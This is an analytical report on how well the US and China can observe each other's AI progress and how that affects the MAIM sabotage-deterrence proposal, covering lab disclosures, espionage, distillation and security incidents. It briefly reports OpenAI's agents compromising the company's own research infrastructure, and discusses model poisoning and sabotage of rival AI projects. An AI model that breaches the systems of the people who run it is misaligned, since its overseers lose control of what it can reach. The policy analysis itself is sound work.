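# How Well the United States and China Can See Each Other's AI Progress, and What the Difference Does to Deterrence

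## Why deterrence between AI rivals depends on seeing each other's progress

In the artificial intelligence (AI) rivalry between the United States and China, observability is how accurately one country can learn, by any means, how far the other's AI development has progressed. An intelligence service may read what developers publish, test their models, photograph their buildings, recruit their staff or break into their networks. Observability is asymmetric when one country can learn more about its rival than the rival can learn about it, and some American analysts think China has that advantage today. Whether they are right matters for the risk of war, because a leading proposal for keeping the rivalry stable relies on each country noticing in time that the other is about to gain a decisive lead.

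A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest capability anyone has reached. Developers train it by running huge quantities of data through specialised chips, and compute means both the chips and the computing time. Training produces a very long list of numbers, called the model weights. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, including a thief who copies the file. Some developers release open-weight models, posting the weights for anyone to download, run and test. Others keep the weights and sell access. Developers also have internal models, which they use or test but have not released. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

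In late 2026 the frontier is largely a contest among three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, whose best models are closed. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, describes dozens of Chinese companies with competitive models, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. Many of them release open weights. In June 2026 even Meituan, a food-delivery company, released a strong model, LongCat 2.0, trained entirely on Chinese chips. Several public estimates put the best Chinese models some months behind the best American ones. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, says the gap may be as large as nine months and lists export controls among the causes.

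### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang set out the deterrence proposal in the paper *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; and Wang at that time ran the data company Scale AI. They named the idea mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), echoing mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff of the Cold War. Under MAIM, states sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance, and the expectation of sabotage discourages rivals from trying.

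The argument starts from the fear that one state could gain sole control of superintelligence. That state would have, in effect, a large staff of superhuman scientists and engineers. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, mention missile defences, drones and cyberweapons as likely products, and think such a state might even escape nuclear deterrence. They worry less about any single weapon than about the leader's ability to develop and field breakthroughs faster than anyone else. Once AI systems carry out AI research without human researchers, which the proposal calls an "intelligence recursion", a lead of a few months could quickly grow much larger. The same process carries a risk that the developer loses control of the resulting AI, so even its allies would have reason for alarm.

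States that fear a rival will gain an AI monopoly will watch for signs of one. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold summarises the proposal as having states mainly track compute, chips and data centers, along with the professional activities of a developer's scientists. This would require no new political decision because, as Hendrycks and Khoja point out, intelligence agencies and cyber commands already spy on rivals' technology and prepare ways to disrupt it.

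If the watching state concludes that a rival is making a bid for dominance, it disables the project. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes escalating options that include cyberattacks, poisoning models and, in extreme cases, destroying data centers or the chip supply chain. Hendrycks and Khoja consider current AI projects easy targets. The hardware costs billions of dollars and sits in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily. Security at most labs is weak, and a hostile power could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

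The threat of attack is supposed to produce restraint. A government that expects rivals to wreck its project has less reason to start one, and rivals that see no such project have no reason to attack. Ordinary AI development would continue. Hendrycks and Khoja hope the arrangement would hold for some years, until states could move to a deterrence regime whose stability they could verify. Critics doubt that governments would carry out such threats, or that the threats would deter anyone.

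Even if governments were willing to sabotage a rival's AI project, the threat would restrain the rival only if they could see what it was doing. They would need to target bids for dominance and leave other projects alone, and *Superintelligence Strategy* itself asks states to "distinguish between destabilizing AI projects and acceptable use". A government that thinks it can hide a project will discount the threat. So will one that expects sabotage whatever it does, since it would gain nothing by holding back.

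### Why prevention needs more knowledge than retaliation

Nuclear deterrence requires less knowledge of a rival than AI deterrence does. A nuclear power threatens to answer an attack with a devastating one of its own. It doesn't need to know much about what the other side is designing or planning, provided that it can recognise an attack, identify the attacker and still fire back. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Delaney, lists seven conditions that made nuclear deterrence work, and the first few concern what each side can see. A launch is an unmistakable red line, meaning an act that a state says or implies it will answer with force or sabotage. It is also visible in time to react, and its origin is clear.

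AI development has no such event. Capability grows gradually, and a rival has to decide how much growth is too much. Wildeford and Delaney add that a developer might conceal its data centers or spread the work over many sites. Even if a rival can see a project, it may not be able to judge how dangerous the resulting AI would be.

MAIM depends on seeing a rival's progress because it calls for states to act before any harm occurs. Hendrycks and Khoja are explicit that a state would disrupt a project when it perceives an imminent threat, rather than retaliate after an attack. They call this preemption, but strategists usually use that word for forestalling an attack that is about to begin. Much of what MAIM envisages is closer to a preventive attack, which aims to stop a rival from gaining a future advantage. Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that the prospect of sabotage can deter even if the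 victim never learns who did it. MAIM therefore depends less than nuclear deterrence does on identifying the attacker, but far more on knowing what a rival is about to achieve.

A better nuclear comparison is the effort to stop other countries from acquiring the bomb. Wildeford and Delaney concede in a footnote that for states outside the recognised nuclear powers, building a weapon is the red line. Hendrycks and Khoja liken MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, and Barnett and Scher cite the American and Israeli cyberattacks on that programme as well as Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's. In those cases, as with AI, governments had to estimate the progress of a project whose owners wanted to hide it. But a nuclear programme has a recognisable end product, a working weapon, and nobody has defined the equivalent for AI as precisely.

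Time makes the demand stricter. Barnett and Scher use the term breakout time for the time a country needs to advance in secret beyond the level of AI that its rivals will tolerate. Let *B* stand for breakout time, *D* for the time a rival takes to detect the advance and *R* for the time it takes to respond. Sabotage can keep the peace only if

*D* + *R* < *B*.

Suppose that breakout takes twelve months and that effective sabotage takes two months to prepare. The rival then has less than ten months to detect the signs, interpret them and persuade its leaders to act. If breakout takes three weeks, the rival has no time unless it prepared the sabotage beforehand. Estimates of *B* differ by about that much. Hendrycks and Khoja cite projections of months to years between the start of an intelligence recursion and superintelligence, while one of their critics, David Abecassis, thinks a recursion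 could take days to weeks. A state that fears the shorter figure has to draw its red line at some activity before the recursion, when the evidence of a bid for dominance will usually be weaker.

Barnett and Scher conclude that stability depends on visibility, the capacity for sabotage and breakout time. They add that labs would therefore have to protect their models from criminals and terrorists while leaving security weak enough for a rival state to see in.

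### Evidence, collection and judgement

Observability has three stages, and a state can fail at any of them. The first is the evidence that exists, such as released models, research papers, construction sites, power contracts and chip orders. Internal models leave fewer traces outside the company. Some of the evidence may be false because, as Arnold notes, a state that fears sabotage has good reason to spread disinformation that understates its progress.

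The next stage is collection, in which the rival's analysts and spies obtain material. Anyone can download open weights, but a foreign government can learn of a conversation inside a lab only through an informant, an intercept or a leak. The last stage is judgement, in which analysts decide what the material means and leaders decide whether to believe them. Analysts may draw the wrong conclusion even when they have a large number of stolen documents.

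Public estimates of the gap between the two countries vary widely, even though everybody has access to the same models. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into a single index, finds that every frontier model since 2023 came from the United States. In its data, which run to about the start of 2026, Chinese models trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and placed it about eight months behind the frontier. That month, Stanford University's AI Index described the performance gap as "effectively closed". According to Business Today (2026), the Index had the top American model 2.7 percent ahead in March. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3 percent in October.

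Part of this disagreement comes from measuring the gap in different units. If scores rise slowly, a model can be eight months behind but score only a few percent lower. The sources also disagree about whether a Chinese model has ever led. In the Stanford report, the two countries have traded the lead several times since early 2025, whereas no Chinese model has led Epoch AI's index.

The choice of test matters even for a single model. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat the leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI in tests of front-end coding, which means building what users see on a web page. The result unsettled policymakers, who had taken comfort in estimates that China lagged by six to 12 months. A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by British and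 American government testers, found that the model trailed in hacking. In a simulated attack on a corporate network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the strongest American models. In another test, of 41 software flaws, it never managed to run code of its choosing on the target, while the strongest models did so in about 20 cases. The testers used few benchmarks and called their results preliminary. But a defence ministry has more reason to care about breaking into networks than about web pages, and by that measure the American lead was still large.

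All of these comparisons concern models that the public can use. A bid for superintelligence would probably be under way in internal models first.

A government can misjudge a rival's AI progress by seeing a threatening project that does not exist (a false positive) or missing one that does (a false negative). In Arnold's example of a false positive, the United States notices China stockpiling advanced chips and concludes that it is racing to build superintelligence, when it is preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. The United States then sabotages a harmless project, and China may retaliate. In Arnold's example of a false negative, American spy agencies fail to detect that a Chinese lab has adopted a powerful new model architecture, the basic design of an AI system. China reaches superintelligence first, and the United States never uses the deterrent it had. Chinese analysts could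 make both mistakes about American companies. A government that acts on thinner evidence will miss fewer real projects but attack more imaginary ones, so it needs better intelligence to reduce both errors together.

### The claim that China sees more

Arnold thinks this problem is worse for the United States than for China. When he wrote in August 2025, at least a dozen American labs were developing frontier models, which in principle gave Chinese intelligence a lot to cover. But he described security as "shockingly lax" even at the largest and most established labs, though he saw some signs of improvement, and wrote that China had already benefited. He thinks Chinese labs are probably much harder for the United States to infiltrate. The leading firms have close ties to the government, which can require their help at any time, and an authoritarian state faces far fewer limits on watching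 its own people for signs of espionage. He concludes that American and allied services are at a serious disadvantage, partly offset by leading Chinese firms' increasing release of open models, which foreigners can examine directly.

This is an informed opinion, which Arnold hedges with "might" and "probably", and its parts need to be tested separately. Hendrycks and Khoja, who disagree with him about MAIM, support his premise about American security, since they also call lab security remarkably lax. The Chinese half is less certain, because a duty to assist the government gives Beijing access to its own companies but does not by itself keep foreign spies out. The number of Chinese developers may be as much of a problem for Washington as secrecy is. Gul thinks it is one reason experienced observers of China are so often caught off guard.

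Most of Arnold's argument also concerns collection. Better access to American secrets improves Beijing's knowledge only if its analysts read the material correctly and its leaders listen. Open models offer some compensation because they are close enough to the frontier to be worth studying. Epoch AI found that in the first months of 2026 the best open models, from any country, trailed the best closed models by about four months on average. But an open-weight release shows only what a developer had finished by the release date, and a government weighing sabotage would need to know what that developer is training now.

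## What American AI companies make public and what they keep inside

A foreign government can legally learn a good deal about American AI, including some things about models still in training. It can learn much less this way about how the companies build their models or what they have achieved since they last published.

### Products, system cards and outside tests

The easiest way to study an American model is to pay for access. A foreign agency, or a company acting for it, can then test the model on its own problems and see where it fails. Former White House official David Edelman explains in the Brookings podcast episode *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) that the company behind a closed model withholds its training data and weights, and controls how the system handles each request. A customer sees the model's answers but can infer only a little about how it produces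 them.

Developers usually publish a system card with a major release, describing the model's abilities, test results and known risks. Some of Anthropic's cards now also estimate how much faster the company's AI is improving. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of 1.5 times or more in September, and the card for a Haiku model gave about 1.7. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, also called an intelligence recursion.) Foreign analysts can therefore read an estimate of the pace of research when the model is released.

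Outside testers provide a check on the companies' claims. The best known is METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, which measures a model's time horizon, the time a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. It estimates that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows roughly tenfold a year.

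Those tests are less informative about work that is hard to grade. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answer, and warned that other abilities may not have sped up as much. Choosing a research direction is also hard to check, so a rival who took a long time horizon as proof of automated research would be going beyond the evidence.

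METR tests some models before they go on sale, and it published summaries of its tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and Claude Opus 5.5 in September. The summaries save a foreign government some expert work, but they cover models that were about to become public anyway.

### The companies' own measures of automated research

The most useful publications for a government worried about an intelligence recursion are those about the labs' own research. On 6 September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of AI labour for every workday of human labour, up from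 less than one before June.

A follow-up on 18 November showed that the use of AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, was still rising. In August, the median researcher used a little over $600 of AI a day at list prices, and OpenAI now put the figure at $2,400. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the heaviest users used up to $23,000 a day.

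The agents also succeeded more often. In October they completed, without human help, 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 percent. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that success rates varied widely by type of work, with 79 percent for monitoring training runs and 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

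OpenAI cautions against reading too much into these figures. People still set its research priorities and decide which results to pursue. Compute limits how many experiments they can run, and the company expects overall progress to be slower than the growth in agent use.

The September publication also contained information that intelligence services normally have to work to obtain. On 20 July, after discovering that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training. It paused one stage of training on its latest models for two weeks. On 7 August it found preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have "critical" cyber capabilities, as its safety policy defines them, and moved work on Astra into more secure environments. Over the following week it gave Astra-class models 59.2 percent less computing capacity and other models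 17.2 percent more. A reader in Beijing could learn all this for free within two months of the shutdown.

Anthropic let outsiders look more closely. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed about fifteen employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They saw internal training data and benchmark scores for unreleased models, but did not ask to use the models. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

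That estimate is very uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. Its main benchmark analysis gave 1.9, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

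### Share filings, buildings and staff

American securities law is another source of information because a company that sells shares to the public must describe its finances and main business risks. Anthropic did so on 26 October in its S-1, the registration document for a share offering. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, counts roughly $800 billion in commitments to buy compute and $131 billion in cash. He interprets the core business plan as recursive self-improvement, and thinks Anthropic expects to lose to rivals without achieving it.

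The filing also gives quarterly revenue and compute costs from the start of 2025 to mid-2026, which Parekh (2026) reproduces in a chart in *AI*. A foreign analyst can use these figures to estimate how fast the company is growing. Its compute commitments are a weaker guide to future capability. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic owes the money even if its customers leave, so a fall in demand could force it to change its plans.

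In the filing, Anthropic warned investors that it "may imminently meet" a threshold in its safety policy called dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company can declare the threshold met only if its capabilities are advancing, or about to advance, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its assessment, thinks Anthropic has already met the threshold. Companies face legal liability for misleading investors, so a rival has reason to take such a statement more seriously than a press release.

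A rival may react to the warning even if it turns out to be wrong. Karl Mueller argues more generally that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, whatever its true state (in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, 2025).

Data centers are harder to hide than software, because a developer that wants to build a large one in the United States usually needs zoning approval, a grid connection and often a permit for its generators, and many of these applications are public records. Edelman says the industry now measures data centers by power supply rather than number of chips. If each chip, with its share of cooling and networking, draws two kilowatts, a one-gigawatt site can power about 500,000. That number is an upper limit on the site's compute, and it doesn't show whether the chips are training a new model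 or serving customers. Announcements are less reliable than permits, since Edelman says far fewer projects are on the way to completion than companies have announced.

Individuals also make information public, though less predictably. Congress publishes most testimony. On 30 September, for example, METR president Chris Painter gave the Senate written evidence about an incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Executives and researchers also post freely. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on X that he agreed with many of the conclusions in METR's assessment, and that nobody could say exactly how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

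Researchers also take their experience from lab to lab, since California law voids most agreements that would stop an employee from joining a competitor. They cannot legally take trade secrets, but a foreign employer can lawfully hire them and benefit from their judgement about which approaches work. Whistleblowers have so far revealed more about company conduct than about technology. In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that the companies held substantial private information about their systems' capabilities and that confidentiality agreements kept staff from raising concerns, but they gave no technical details.

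### What the law requires

Most of this disclosure is voluntary, but California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has made some of it compulsory since 1 January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework that covers, among other things, catastrophic risks from the internal use of their models. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model when they release it, including a summary of their risk assessments. They may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

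The same act requires developers to tell the state more than they tell the public. They must regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, and report serious safety incidents to it. The act exempts these documents from public records requests. It also protects employees who work on such risks if they report dangers to the authorities.

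New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act follows much the same model but does not take effect until 1 January 2027.

In the European Union, the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has had power to enforce them since August 2026. Developers must publish a summary of their training data and, on request, give the EU's AI Office more detailed technical documents in confidence. They must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass a set amount of training compute, which could be well before release. Regulators in Sacramento and Brussels may therefore know of a model before the public does, and before a rival government that reads only public documents.

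### What stays inside

The best American models are closed, so a foreign government cannot study their internals, retrain them or run them outside their developers' control unless it steals the weights. OpenAI released an open-weight model, gpt-oss, in 2025, but it was not the company's strongest.

The companies also withhold much of the evidence behind their published conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR's evaluators found most informative. The company's stated aim was to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR was able to list the main kinds of evidence it had to leave out. Mowshowitz notes that these include an analysis of what might slow progress, and Cotra notes that they include METR's reasons for thinking that AI causes most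 of the acceleration. A rival would need this evidence to judge whether the acceleration will continue.

Redaction can change a reader's impression. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of a risk report that Anthropic wrote in August. In the public version, Anthropic put the speed-up in its research at less than a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. Both versions are consistent with the data, but an analyst in Beijing who read the public one could easily have thought Anthropic was further from the threshold than it was.

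METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's earlier report on the same risks, from February, did not adequately support its case. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that METR thought provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse. METR had also seen five passages withheld from the public and some results of Anthropic's internal monitoring for signs of acceleration. It remained unconvinced even with this additional evidence, so some of what outsiders would like to know may be unclear to Anthropic too.

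The largest gap is between the models companies sell and the ones they use internally. Anyone who looks only at Anthropic's public models can argue that progress has continued at its old pace, apart from a single jump with the Mythos model. Mowshowitz was always sceptical of that argument, and thinks it fails once the internal models are included. A foreign intelligence service that relied on released products could therefore have missed the acceleration.

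Two mathematical announcements in December 2026 made the gap visible. On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper settling the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about whether certain operations on infinite-dimensional spaces always leave some smaller space in place. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), from the site Matemáticas y sus fronteras, explains that an internal model found the argument and that proof-checking software confirmed a formal version. Two days later OpenAI released six papers disproving the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem in topology. An internal model produced that result too, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026).

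A rival can check such proofs and be certain that both companies have systems that can produce them. But a proof alone does not show how much compute the search used, how often the model failed before finding it, or whether the model is good at designing AI.

The delay before outsiders learn about a company's models varies. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, according to the model's system card, and released it in March 2023, about seven months later. It disclosed the July training pause in its 2026 publication, after seven weeks. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) made public on 5 November that Anthropic's models of 15 July 2026 might plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold, a delay of sixteen weeks. METR still judged the risk of catastrophe from them to be low. Some models never go on sale, and METR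 dates those by the day they became available to most Anthropic employees, a date outsiders usually don't have.

### What an outsider can work out

Released models and verified proofs give a foreign analyst a firm lower bound on American capability, but nothing in the public record sets an upper bound. A developer can do anything that the models it sells can do, and it can often get more from the same model by running it for longer or in more copies. Wildeford, in a post that Mowshowitz quotes, suggests that companies use very roughly 10,000 times as much compute as ordinary users.

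The direction is also fairly clear. OpenAI's agents are taking on longer tasks, and METR's estimates for Anthropic all show some acceleration. But those estimates range from a speedup of 1.1 times, which is hardly any change, to 2.9 times, which is almost a tripling.

Trying to work out how far the companies have automated their research makes the uncertainty worse. Cotra shows how an outsider might attempt it. Suppose that the rate at which researchers find improvements, *r*, depends equally on their labour, *L*, and the compute they have for experiments, *E*:

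*r* ∝ √(*L* × *E*).

Cotra thinks that doubling overall progress would require researchers to find improvements two to three times as fast. If *E* stays the same, AI would have to multiply their labour by four to nine. After allowing for ideas becoming harder to find, she estimates about ten. In informal polls, Anthropic staff put their own speed-up at about twelve, though METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. The required multiplier depends heavily on the assumed formula. If the exponent on labour were a third instead of a half, finding improvements two to three times as fast would require AI to multiply labour by eight to 27.

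Figures on code have a similar problem. Kwa, a METR researcher, analysed a productivity figure that Anthropic published for the second quarter of 2026. He notes that if work other than coding is a strict bottleneck, and coding used to take half of a researcher's time, even instant coding could at most double the researcher's output. Kwa says that colleagues at METR disagree with his modelling, and a foreign analyst with the same public numbers would be no better able to settle the disagreement.

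American AI companies publish even less about their training methods, because those are what they most want to keep from competitors. A rival can see that American models have improved but often cannot tell whether the cause was more compute, better data or a new technique. The cause matters to a government judging whether a lead will last, because it can estimate another country's chip supply far more easily than it can predict a new technique.

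Whether lawful disclosure arrives soon enough depends on breakout time. The two 2026 cases became public after seven and sixteen weeks. Either delay would leave a rival time to respond if breakout took a year, but not if it took three weeks.

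## What leaks or is stolen from American AI companies

A spy inside an American AI company could report a breakthrough within days, long before the company disclosed it. Spies can also steal information about internal models that never go on sale, as well as the weights needed to run them. Stolen plans and test results warn Beijing of what a company has achieved or is about to try, which gives it longer to respond, while stolen weights let it run the model itself.

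### What each kind of loss would tell Beijing

The record of an executive meeting might show when a company intends to start a large training run, how much compute it has set aside and how soon it expects AI to take over its research. No released model reveals any of this. Plans change, though, and executives can be wrong about their own companies.

Test results are better evidence of what a company can do now. A spy who copied the private version of Anthropic's August risk report, for example, would have learned that the company was closer to its threshold than the public version suggested. Beijing's analysts would still have had to decide how much to trust the company's estimate.

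Training methods, source code and chip designs would help China understand why American models have improved, and so judge whether the American lead is likely to last. They would also help Chinese developers build better models, but only after further work. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, makes this point in his congressional testimony, *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* (2026). He contrasts such secrets with model weights, which a thief can use immediately and without paying for any of the training. He adds that the secrets are hard to protect because so many engineers and support staff need them.

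Chinese experts who had the weights of an internal model could test it in private for as long as they liked, without the limits the developer places on customers. They would know very well what the American company had on the day of the theft, but much less about what it would have six months later. They would also need chips to run the model. A companion brief, *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* (Mahmood 2026), cites an estimate that all Chinese organisations together own about a fifth as much AI computing power as Google alone. China could therefore run a stolen model, but probably in far fewer copies than its developer could, and automated research depends on running many copies.

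In the timing condition *D* + *R* < *B*, *D* is the time a rival takes to detect an advance. Warning shortens *D*, and stolen weights can too, but stolen weights also bring the thief closer to its own breakout.

Researchers who work on a new model may be able to see both its test results and the plans for its successor, so an intruder who takes over their accounts may find both. The company may never work out which the intruder was after, and the intruder could also use the same access for sabotage.

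### Cases with an alleged Chinese link

AI companies can lose secrets in several ways. Employees can copy files, pass on what they know, or expose material by accident. Hackers can break into a company's network directly or through a supplier whose software the company uses. A customer without access to the company's internal systems can also ask a model millions of questions and use the answers to train another model, which is called distillation.

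The best-documented theft was by an insider, Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer who joined Google in 2019. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, published in January 2026, he copied more than two thousand pages of confidential documents between about May 2022 and April 2023. Meanwhile, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and began setting up another. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. Prosecutors indicted him in March 2024, about 22 months after the copying began.

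A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. For the espionage counts, prosecutors had to prove that he intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled on 20 August that they had not proved this and threw out those counts. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that he upheld the seven trade-secret counts. The ruling described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

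Chhabria later sentenced Ding to 12 months in prison, and the Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage counts. ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that the State Department imposed sanctions in October on Ding's company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, and four others. China's commerce ministry replied that the country's AI achievements had nothing to do with stolen trade secrets.

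Mahmood told Congress in April, before the August ruling, that an encounter with Chinese intelligence officers had prompted the thefts. His account goes further than what prosecutors proved. Their evidence included Ding's application to a government talent programme in Shanghai, in which he wrote that he planned to help China reach the international level in computing infrastructure. The judge did not think the evidence as a whole was enough.

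Even if the Chinese government had received every page, it would have learned little about how close Google was to superintelligence. The documents described Google's chips, its networking equipment and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one machine. This information is valuable to anyone building an AI data center, but it doesn't include a model or a record of what Google's models could do.

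Hackers have also tried to get in from outside. OpenAI reported in October 2024 that SweetSpecter, a group it suspected of being based in China, had sent its employees emails containing malware. OpenAI said its defences stopped the messages before they reached work inboxes. Mahmood's brief treats the episode as proof that Chinese groups regard AI developers as high-value targets. It probably is, but it shows only an attempted intrusion.

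The largest operations that American companies attribute to Chinese developers involve distillation. In February 2026 OpenAI told a House committee that it had seen signs of distillation by several major Chinese developers and some university laboratories. Anthropic reported the same month that three developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had conducted more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of those exchanges to MiniMax. The total averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy legitimate customer could match, so Anthropic had to look for patterns across accounts. Google and xAI have made similar accusations. Outsiders cannot easily check these accusations, because the evidence is in the companies' own records.

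How much distillation has helped China is unclear. Mahmood argues that it probably explains why the best Chinese models have consistently stayed a few months behind the American frontier, since independent research would produce a less regular gap. But in the Epoch AI index he relies on, the gap has ranged from four to 14 months. Chinese developers also read the same published research as everyone else, which could keep them a roughly constant distance behind. Mahmood concedes that the effect of distillation is hard to estimate. He also mentions that DeepSeek's V3 model often identified itself as ChatGPT, which fits his argument, but V3 could have learned to do this from the many ChatGPT conversations on the public web.

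Distillation is a poor source of warning because it draws on models that a company already sells, which a foreign agency can test lawfully anyway. It may even mislead the agency, since the defences listed in Mahmood's brief include altering a model's answers and feeding false data to suspected copyists. An agency whose accounts attracted suspicion might be testing a deliberately worsened model, and could underestimate the real one.

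American companies can also learn something about Chinese projects by detecting distillation. Anthropic said it caught MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and that it could follow the work from data collection to launch.

### Cases that show weak security

Several other incidents involve no known Chinese connection. They matter here because a capable foreign service could have exploited the same weaknesses.

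On 30 September 2026 OpenAI found a recording device hidden in a conference room that its executives used. Police arrested an OpenAI engineer on 9 October, and prosecutors charged him with intercepting private conversations. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that he had been near the room about half a dozen times in September, though he was not authorized to use it. OpenAI dismissed him and said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data.

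The engineer is a Saudi national, and prosecutors allege he had contacts with the Saudi royal family, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* (2026). He pleaded not guilty in November. A judge agreed on 24 November to release him on a $1 million bond, and his trial is due to begin in January. His lawyer says prosecutors have admitted finding no new evidence that he stole trade secrets or worked as a Saudi agent, according to *OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获准100万美元保释，将戴电子脚镣居家候审* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Prosecutors say the defence is wrong to assume their investigation has ended.

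Whatever the court decides, someone who could record OpenAI's executives would get better warning than any outside test of its models could provide. The recordings might well include the date of the next training run, though they would not contain model weights.

The same month, Cathedral, a security start-up, used AI agents to look for weaknesses and entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software, according to Abdullahi (2026) in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*. The agents reached salary records and internal messages. AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026) reports that they also reached meeting notes, and that Anthropic's monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it. Anthropic shut off the access the same day. It said that the researchers had not reached weights, source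 code or customers' conversations with Claude, and that Cathedral had overstated the risk and broken the rules for outside security research. Cathedral says it followed accepted research standards.

The intrusion therefore did not reach what Anthropic guards most closely. But a foreign intelligence service would look for plans in meeting notes and internal messages. A company that protects its weights well can still reveal a good deal about its plans in advance, because hundreds of people need to read ordinary business documents every day.

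The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging systems early in 2023 and taken details of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker did not get into the systems where OpenAI builds its models. Executives told the staff but not the public or the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

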